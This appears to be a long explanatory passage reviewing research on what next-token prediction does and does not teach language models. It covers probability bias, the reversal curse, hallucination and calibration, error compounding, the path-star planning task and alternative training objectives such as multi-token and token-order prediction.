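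McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's accuracy depends on how probable the correct answer is, using 100 sentences from a news site. They made less likely versions by swapping in improbable words of the same length, and very unlikely ones by also shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its errors tended to make the text more probable. For example, it decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 got 97% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

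They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are about equally difficult:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

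A cipher shift of 3 is common in text because Julius Caesar used it, and the formula with 9/5 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), and web text mentions the two orders about equally often. This suggests that the sorting result isn't only due to reverse order being harder.

The gap between tasks comes mainly from the data. The cross-entropy loss does not favour a shift of 3 over a shift of 2, so a training set with plenty of both would presumably close the gap. The model's tendency to give probable answers comes more from the objective, which rewards it for predicting which sentences are likely, though the data determine which ones those are.

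These results are now dated. GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any steps, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not impossible. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It joined second letters with 99.9% accuracy. The gap had disappeared on most of the task pairs, but it reappeared when the researchers made the items harder. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, and it generally used more reasoning tokens on improbable ones.

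Newer models decode rare shifts far better. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) included all 25 shifts in a study of prompting methods. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting decoded 98.4% of the words, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2%. But every answer was a short string that is common in text, so these scores don't show whether improbable answers are still harder to get right.

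*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly doubted its answer because the result didn't make sense as English. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a bias towards likely text could survive in written reasoning. In a more controlled test, described in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which letter shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, yet each model consistently favoured some over others.

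Familiar puzzles cause a similar problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous puzzles so that the answers became trivial. When models got these wrong, they often gave the answer to the original puzzle, and all of them did better when the same easy problem appeared in a different setting. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine state-of-the-art models answered plain questions worded like riddles. They answered as if there were a trick in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles, so they partly distinguished the two.

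The largest recent gap in performance is between common and rare programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In esoteric languages, which few people use, the best result was 11.2%. The problems were the same, so they can't explain the drop. However, many esoteric languages are awkward by design, and a good Python programmer would struggle with them too. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of rarity in the training data from the effect of the language's difficulty.

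### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*".

The loss on that sentence includes a cost for predicting *Abyssal Melodies* after the composer's name. Training therefore raises

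P(*Abyssal Melodies* | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of)

To answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the model needs a high value for

P(Uriah Hawthorne | Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?)

The loss for the sentence doesn't include this second probability, because the name comes first and the model has to predict it before the title appears. Gradient descent directly changes what the model predicts after the name. It could change what the model predicts after the title only as a side effect, through parameters that both predictions share.

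This is consistent with the chain rule, by which predicting in one order loses nothing, because the chain rule is about the probability of a whole text. With a perfect left-to-right model, one could in principle find the answer by calculating the probability of "[name] is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" for every possible name and picking the highest. But a model that generates the next token after a question doesn't perform this search.

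Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of 30 invented facts linking names to descriptions, each fact written in 30 paraphrases. When given a description, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of questions if the description had come first in training, but for none if the name had come first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one from the training set. Larger models, more data and adding other facts in both orders didn't help.

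They also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 trained on. The gap probably arises because text about a celebrity often goes on to name a parent, while few texts start from the parent.

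The failure therefore needs both a one-directional loss and data that state a fact in only one order. Adding more text doesn't easily fix the data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure's persistence to Zipf's law, under which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely, so even a training set the size of the internet will contain many facts in only one order.

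One remedy was to train on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping strings such as names intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They still predicted the next token, so the improvement came from the order of the tokens.

Changing the objective can also reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, on a reversal task. Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The fine-tuning result is more convincing, because a method designed to avoid the curse raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

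Researchers have used the term "factorization curse" for the wider problem that a model that learns to predict a text in one order may fail when a question requires another. Training that hides tokens at random will sometimes hide the name and leave the title visible, so the loss then includes predicting the name from the title. Diffusion language models train in roughly this way, and one of them, LLaDA, did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line that comes before a given line of a Chinese poem.

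The reversal curse limits what a model can recall, not what it can infer. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the fact was in its context. A chat assistant that searches the web can therefore often avoid the problem, and a reasoning model could list likely names and check each one by recalling the fact in the direction it learned.

### Why a good predictor makes false statements

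Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Adam Kalai, who has written about the subject, asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some false statements repeat errors in the training text, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that prediction would produce others even if every training document were true.

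Suppose a model trains on a large number of true birthday notices, and 20% of them state a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the data. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of items seen exactly once as the approximate chance that the next item will be new, so about 20% of future notices will state a birthday the model has never seen.

A model that gave no probability to notices of birthdays not in its training data would have an infinite loss when one appeared. To predict well, it has to give them about 20% of its probability. The dates can't be predicted, so the best it can do is spread that probability evenly over all 365 days. If the model generates notices from the same probabilities, about 20% will be about birthdays not in its training data, and 364 out of 365 of those will be false.

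The argument needs the model to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things happen. Here, the statements to which it gives a certain probability must occur about that often in real text. For n training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

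where the first two quantities are shares of the total. The bound is only useful when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays there are 364 falsehoods per fact, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound guarantees nothing. It works better for facts with many more possible variations, such as who ate what, where and why. The formula also assumes that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, without such an assumption the error term grows with the number of documents, until the bound is empty.

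Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tightened the result and extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their version reduces the 0.82 to 2/364, or about 0.005. If 20% of 100 million training examples are facts seen once, a calibrated model must make false statements at least 18% of the time.

They also derived a more general result, which links making true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random picks from E possible falsehoods. The model "accepts" any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. It can make two kinds of mistake:

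- It accepts falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so if the model accepts 10% of all falsehoods, it must generate falsehoods more than 10% of the time.
- It rejects truths. If the rejected truths make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model also puts about 10% of its own probability on rejected statements. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/E, and there are few truths compared with falsehoods, so truths can account for very little of that 10%. The rest goes to falsehoods.

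Each kind of item makes up half of the test, so adding the two contributions gives

false statements ≥ 2 × test error − (truths ÷ falsehoods) − miscalibration

A calibrated model will therefore make false statements wherever its probabilities don't separate truth from falsehood. Sometimes the cause is that the data don't contain the fact, and sometimes the cause is the architecture. A three-word n-gram model's context is too short to include the "she" or "he" that began the sentence, so it gets at least half of its answers wrong when choosing between "out of her mind" and "out of his mind". DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes the word as four tokens rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly.

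The bounds apply to any calibrated model of the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time, so they would also apply to a diffusion model that matched the distribution equally well. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for false statements about sums, which follow rules, or about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make a false statement, but it would predict text poorly. The word "must" in the title of their paper applies only to calibrated models, and developers can change a base model after pretraining.

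### Does grading reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements aren't inevitable after pretraining but persist because of how benchmarks award points. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way.

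"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1 point, by answering, so it should say "I don't know". At 95% it would average 0.5 points and should answer. The paper recommends that the main benchmarks adopt this scoring, because otherwise models that guess will keep winning on the leaderboards developers care about.

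The arithmetic is right, but it only shows what a model should do to maximize its score, not how many of the false statements in real products come from benchmark grading. Benchmarks usually rank finished models, and a developer can reward "I don't know" in training and accept a slightly lower score. Kalai and colleagues cite post-training methods that reduce some kinds of falsehood. A model might also learn to guess on tests and express doubt elsewhere, as many students do. The proposal still seems worthwhile because it would reduce the penalty for admitting doubt, but it can only work well if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right.

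### Calibration before and after post-training

A model that answers questions is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem instead concerns the mix of statements a model generates. A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday isn't calibrated in their sense, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still be accurate. So reducing false statements doesn't have to make a model's confidence less reliable.

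Log loss rewards calibration directly, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Statisticians call such a loss proper. If a model were systematically too confident, lowering its confidence would lower the loss, so training would tend to make that change.

Rewarding correct answers, by contrast, pushes a model towards always choosing the answer that is most often right. Suppose that, in a set of similar questions, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. As training pushes p towards 1, the model's probabilities no longer reflect that A is wrong 40% of the time.

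OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and that the match was clearly worse afterwards. Newer measurements mostly agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. It also found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

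Base and instruction-tuned models share an architecture and a pretraining history, so a difference in calibration between them points to the later training as the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat template, which suggests that the chat format does not explain the difference. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

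The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is less consistent. *BaseCal* (2026) cites work in which both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback cause overconfidence. Instruction tuning usually keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the overconfidence it causes may come from the data. If the example responses are always confident, a model can learn to sound confident even on questions it can't answer reliably.

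Some researchers have tried to correct a model's overconfidence by using probabilities from its base model. This seems to work poorly for models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models and found that the base model's probabilities were a worse guide to correctness than how often the reasoning model's repeated answers agreed. A base model's probabilities may be unreliable when they depend on a long chain of reasoning that it would never have written.

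Developers can also train for calibration explicitly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used a model's repeated attempts at a problem to set targets for the confidence it should state, then trained the model on those targets before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and with several kinds of reinforcement learning. Models therefore seem to lose calibration because the reward leaves it out, and developers can add it back.

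## Whether next-token training can teach planning

Planning a text means choosing an early token with a later one in mind. A poet who wants a line to end in "rabbit" has to choose the earlier words to fit that ending. Some researchers doubt that a next-token model can plan, because it writes in order, can't go back to change a token, and is trained to predict one token at a time. They argue that small errors add up as the model writes, and that teacher forcing, which always gives the model the true preceding text during training, can keep it from learning to look ahead.

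### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun made the argument about accumulating errors in a set of slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one mistake is 87%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 18%, but it rises to 86% again if the answer is 2,000 tokens long. According to the slide, the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

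The algebra is fine, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. What matters is whether real models meet its assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't need independence. By the chain rule, the probability of an answer with no mistakes is exactly

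(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where e₁ is the chance of a mistake at the first token, e₂ the chance of one at the second if the first was right, and so on. The argument does need these chances to stay roughly constant, and they may not. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% per token on a tenth of all questions and makes no errors on the rest. Its error rate on the first token is 1%, as in the example above, but about 90% of its 200-token answers contain no mistakes, compared with 13% under LeCun's formula. The longer an answer has gone well, the more likely it is that the question was an easy one.

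A longer answer isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong. Many tokens are nearly certain once the model has chosen a few key ones, as "Darwin" is after "Charles". Writing out a calculation step by step takes more tokens than giving only the result, but often makes the result more likely to be right.

The most doubtful assumption is that a model can't recover from an error. Suppose a model's chance of going off track is 0.01 at each token and, once it is off track, its chance of getting back on is 0.1 at each token. The chance of being off track then settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%, however long the text gets. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the chance of recovery is zero. Miranda proposes comparing both kinds of formula with data from systems in which a verifier guides the model.

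Models don't always recover from their mistakes, though. Human chess commentary rarely says that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board, so a model that makes this mistake has been trained on few examples of how to continue, and may build on the error. Models can learn to check and correct their work, partly through the reward-based training described later. LeCun's argument is a good reason for concern about long tasks in which one error ruins the result and nothing checks the output, but it doesn't show that long outputs must fail in general.

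### A small task that defeats teacher forcing

The compounding argument assumes that training has produced a next-token predictor that is right 99% of the time. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that for some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate predictor, even on the same kind of problems the model trained on.

Their example is the path-star task. A path-star graph has a start node from which several branches lead outwards without ever meeting. Here is a small one with two branches:

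5 → 8 → 2 → 7

5 → 3 → 9 → 6

The model receives the six arrows in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (7). It has to write the path from one to the other, which is 5, 8, 2, 7.

The easy way to solve this is backwards. Only one arrow leads to 7, and it comes from 2. Only one leads to 2, and it comes from 8, which is next to the start. But the model has to write 8 before 2, so it must do these look-ups internally before it writes the first step.

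Teacher forcing turns this answer into three separate predictions:

| Path shown to the model | Node to predict | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Working out which branch ends at 7 |
| 5, 8 | 2 | Finding the arrow that starts at 8 |
| 5, 8, 2 | 7 | Finding the arrow that starts at 2 |

A model can therefore predict most nodes on the path with a single look-up each, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model learns the shortcut quickly, and the later nodes then produce almost no further correction. After that, it can learn how to find the right branch only from the first step.

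Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one token gives the model too little to learn from. To get the first step right, the model has to chain several look-ups together, and a chain with even one wrong look-up does no better than a guess. If each of four look-ups had ten candidate operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations would work, and a nearly correct combination would not lower the training loss.

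The average loss can make this failure look minor. If a graph has two branches and the answer is 20 tokens long, a model that guesses the first step and gets everything else right will give a wrong answer half the time. But its loss is 1 bit on the first step and almost none elsewhere, which averages about 0.05 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 1.04.

### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples for each type of graph: GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already pretrained on text; and Mamba, a state space model trained from scratch. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different node numbers, drawn from 100 possibilities. The models mostly did about as well as picking a branch at random. On graphs with five branches, where a random pick is right 20% of the time,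 the three scored 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2%. Since a transformer and a state space model failed in the same way, the transformer design is not the cause.

To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a first step along a randomly chosen branch. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed that branch to its end over 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

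They then changed the training in two ways. In one, the model wrote the path in reverse, starting from the goal. In the other, which they call teacherless training, they replaced the visible part of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, counting the start as one of the nodes on each path:

| Graph | Chance | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Hidden answer |
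|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, 5 nodes per path | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 branches, 20 nodes per path | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 branches, 5 nodes per path | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 branches, 5 nodes per path | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 branches, 5 nodes per path | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Reversing the path also worked for the two models trained from scratch, except with 20 branches. Training on reversed paths is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the objective fails here only when the tokens are in a particular order, as in the reversal curse.

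Hiding the answer was less reliable. GPT-Mini solved only the simplest graph this way and Mamba solved none, probably because the task was too hard for them to learn without a shortcut. But where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the last nodes first and worked back towards the start, which is the easy method it had not learned from ordinary training.

Errors did not accumulate much in these experiments. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini completed paths as long as 40 nodes with high accuracy. Almost all of the failure occurred at the first step, so this is a different problem from the error accumulation LeCun described.

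Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no check added afterwards can rescue such a model seems too strong for this task. A wrong path ends at the wrong node, so a program could reject it and have the model generate another. With five branches, this would take about five attempts on average, as long as the guesses varied. Retrying becomes impractical when a task has many such choices in a row, since ten choices among five options make nearly ten million combinations.

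They also suggest that the problem extends to fiction. In a story with a twist, the author has to know the secret before writing the conflict it explains. A model trained on such stories sees the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it could learn to write resolutions that follow from what came before without learning to set them up. They did not test this conjecture or try models larger than GPT-2 Large. Their closest experiment to an everyday task was three-digit addition, where hiding the answer made learning more efficient than ordinary training did, and writing the digits in reverse made it slightly more efficient still.

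### Is the task hard because of planning?

Later work confirmed the failure but disputed its cause. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced it with small transformers and then trained a model to predict only the first step. The model still did no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same, and the result fits their account, in which the shortcut removes the help that the other steps could have given in learning the first step but doesn't interfere with learning it directly. This leaves open why the first step is so hard to learn alone.

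The result depends partly on how the task presents the graph. When Frydenlund kept the arrows of each branch together and put the question before the graph, an ordinary left-to-right transformer solved the task in all 11 runs at every size tested, from two to five branches. But this arrangement made the task much easier, because it always put the first node of the correct branch at a fixed distance from the goal.

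Overfitting also contributes to the failure. With 100 possible node numbers, even the smallest graph allows over 10¹⁸ different questions, so a model practically never sees the same graph with two different goals. It can memorize accidental links between the graph and the answer without learning that the goal matters. Adding the same graph with a second goal to the training data helped most of the models. With this addition and more layers, a bidirectional transformer trained by masked-token prediction solved the original task in at least 10 of 11 runs at every size.

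A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn the task too. The experiments generated new graphs throughout training to prevent memorization. That alone was not enough, even for a graph of nine nodes, but several small changes were:

- hiding or replacing some of the revealed path tokens during training
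- training on graphs whose branches fork, then testing on the original kind
- mixing graphs of different sizes
- asking for the path to any node on a branch instead of always the last one

Asking for any node on the branch is the most revealing change, because it leaves the shortcut in place. In the small graph above, the goal would sometimes be 8, which is the first step itself, sometimes 2, which takes one look-up, and sometimes 7, which takes two. The model gets easy versions that build up to the hard one. Frydenlund concludes that a model needs training examples that break the task into smaller parts, and that blocking the shortcut is one way to provide them.

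Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In one variant, the model had to begin by listing the first node of every branch paired with that branch's last node, in sorted order. It learned to identify the first and last nodes and to sort them, but in 76 of 80 runs it didn't learn the task. Following the arrows from one given end of a branch to the other involves no choice between branches, so the difficulty seems to be in reconstructing the shuffled graph.

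These results undermine the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this kind of task, though the shortcut does remove useful training signal. They also leave a serious gap, because every method worked on small graphs but broke down as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund can't fully explain why. A researcher can add the easier examples to an artificial task, but a model trained on novels gets only those the novels happen to contain.

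### Tasks with many right answers

A path-star problem has one solution, but a request for a joke or a new exam question has many. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed small tasks to imitate such requests. They give the example of the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever wrote it must have had the punchline in mind before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

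In the simplest task, every "parent" symbol has a set of "children", and the model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. Naming the parent is a simple look-up once both children are written. Choosing the second child is hard because it must share a parent with the first, and the model hasn't written that parent yet. Putting the parent first would remove the difficulty, but in some of the other tasks, no reordering of the tokens helps.

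The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from each other. If a model writes 100 strings and 60 are valid, but 20 of those come from the training data and 10 more are repeats, it scores 30%. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on four such tasks. Teacherless training gave higher scores than next-token training, and the resulting models copied less from the training data. Diffusion models also did better than next-token models.

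The result is milder than the path-star failure. Models trained on next-token prediction did learn these tasks, but they needed more data to do them well. But the effect appeared even when a model had to look only two tokens ahead. It also doesn't depend on piecing together a shuffled graph in the prompt, so Frydenlund's main criticism doesn't apply. It is unknown how far the effect carries over to real jokes or research ideas, since the tasks measure novelty only within a fixed set of rules.

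Sampling may also cause part of the trouble. Nagarajan and colleagues put a random string in front of each training example and a new one in front of each request. The outputs then varied even when the model always chose its most probable token, and the scores were about as good as with ordinary random sampling, or better. They suggest that introducing randomness at the start lets a model develop a single idea, whereas introducing it token by token requires the model to keep track of many ideas at once.

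### Evidence that trained models plan

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that a large model plans ahead. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They broke down the model's activations into features, which are components that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and another rhyme, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

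The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". This is stronger evidence of planning than finding the word in the activations, because it shows that the model used the planned word to choose the words before it. But the researchers didn't find such features in every poem they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show that next-token prediction alone taught it to plan.

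Next-token prediction could have taught a model to plan rhymes in two ways. Human poets choose the words of a line to lead up to the rhyme, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can predict those words better. The model also uses calculations from earlier positions to predict the rhyming word, so an error on that word leads training to adjust those calculations too.

This second effect is limited in the path-star task, since a look-up in the prompt already predicts the later nodes. Poetry doesn't offer such a complete shortcut. It also contains many easy cases, such as short lines and common rhymes, which may provide the gradual steps that Frydenlund found necessary. Together, this evidence suggests that next-token training can teach planning when planning improves prediction and the text contains simpler versions of the problem, but that it can fail badly when a shortcut predicts nearly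 everything.

A model can also plan in writing. If it first wrote out the path-star route backwards from the goal, each step would be a single look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that training on these steps avoids the failure, but point out that nobody knows what the equivalent steps would be for writing a novel.

### Objectives that look further ahead

If predicting one token encourages shortcuts, an obvious remedy is to make the model predict more of the future. In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed for large language models in 2024, a shared network processes the text and several output heads each predict a token at a different distance. With N heads, the loss is

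loss = −(1/T) × the sum over all positions t of [log P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) + … + log P(wₜ₊N | w₁, …, wₜ)]

With three heads, a model that has processed "The dog chased" has to predict "the", "cat" and "upstairs" at once. The head that predicts "upstairs" doesn't receive "the cat" as input. In the path-star task, a head that predicts the second node likewise doesn't receive the first, so it can't just look up the arrow from one to the other.

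The heads predict separately, so using them all to write text can produce mismatched words. Suppose the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". One head gives 50% each to "New" and "Los", and the other gives 50% each to "York" and "Angeles". Sampling from the two separately produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a different version for its DeepSeek-V3 model. There the extra heads work in sequence, and each one also receives the true token just before the one it has to predict. The added terms are then of the form

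−log P(wₜ₊ₙ | w₁, …, wₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

This avoids mismatched pairs like "New Angeles", but it also brings back some teacher forcing, since the head that predicts "upstairs" now receives "cat".

Predicting exact tokens quickly becomes difficult as the distance increases. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained a small model with 16 heads and found that the loss rose with each step further ahead. They propose an easier target, token-order prediction, in which the model ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. A token that first appears d places ahead gets a score of W − d, where W is the size of the window, and tokens that don't appear in the window get no score. A softmax turns the scores into target proportions. One extra layer is trained to predict these proportions, and its cross-entropy loss is added to the usual loss.

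With a window of four, after "The dog chased", "the" gets a score of 3, "cat" 2 and "upstairs" 1, which makes the targets 67%, 24% and 9%. Each further place divides the target by e, or about 2.7, so even with a window of thousands of tokens, about 98% of the weight falls on the next four if they are all different. The method therefore mostly trains the model to predict the next few tokens, which may be why changing the window from 4 to 4,096 tokens made no consistent difference to the results.

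Belief State Transformers, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, use two networks. One processes the beginning of a text and the other processes the end, from right to left. From both summaries together, the model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the end:

loss = −log P(next token | beginning, end) − log P(previous token | beginning, end)

Training averages this over the many ways to choose a beginning and an end. For the small graph, the beginning might be the problem plus the start node, 5, and the end might be the goal, 7, so the model has to predict 8 and 2. Predicting 2 from 7 is the first step of the easy backwards solution, so the objective directly teaches what teacher forcing left out. Hu and colleagues reported success on path-star graphs, but Frydenlund argues that the task is too sensitive to small details to be a good test of new designs.

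*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses future-summary prediction, in which an added head predicts a summary of a longer stretch of future text instead of its exact tokens. The loss is the next-token loss plus a penalty for errors in the summary. The summary can be as simple as the set of words that will appear, in any order. It can also be the internal representation produced by a second model that processes the text from right to left, which is a form of latent prediction. The paper reports improvements over both next-token and multi-token prediction on mathematics, reasoning and coding, in models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

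### Do these objectives produce better models?

On path-star graphs, looking further ahead clearly helps. Zuhri and colleagues trained small transformers with each objective on 300,000 examples and measured how often they found the path:

| Objective | 3 branches, 3 nodes | 3 branches, 5 nodes | 5 branches, 3 nodes | 5 branches, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
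| Multi-token, 2 heads | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Multi-token, 4 heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek version, 2 heads | 100% | 32.5% | 100% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek version, 4 heads | 100% | 33.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The DeepSeek version failed on longer paths, while ordinary multi-token prediction with four heads succeeded on those with three branches. The true tokens that the DeepSeek version receives may have made the shortcut available again. That can't fully explain the results, because with two heads the DeepSeek version solved one graph that ordinary multi-token prediction did not.

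On ordinary language tasks the gains are smaller and less consistent. According to Zuhri and colleagues, the original results of Gloeckle and colleagues showed improvements in coding for larger models, but losses for models below roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and weaker scores on standard language benchmarks. Predicting four tokens also worked better for coding than predicting eight. Zuhri and colleagues ran their own comparison at up to 7 billion parameters and 104 billion tokens. For the mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), they gave the models further training on mathematical text. The largest models scored as follows:

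| Objective | HellaSwag (common sense) | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 67.4 | 24.3 | 53.5 | 21.7 |
| Multi-token | 65.9 | 23.4 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek version | 66.0 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Token order | 68.7 | 30.9 | 55.6 | 20.4 |

Token-order prediction scored higher on most tests, but next-token prediction was better on MATH and slightly better on one of the two coding benchmarks. Token-order prediction was clearly better on the other coding benchmark. The DeepSeek version's very low mathematics scores probably reflect a problem in that training run, which Zuhri and colleagues suspect was overfitting.

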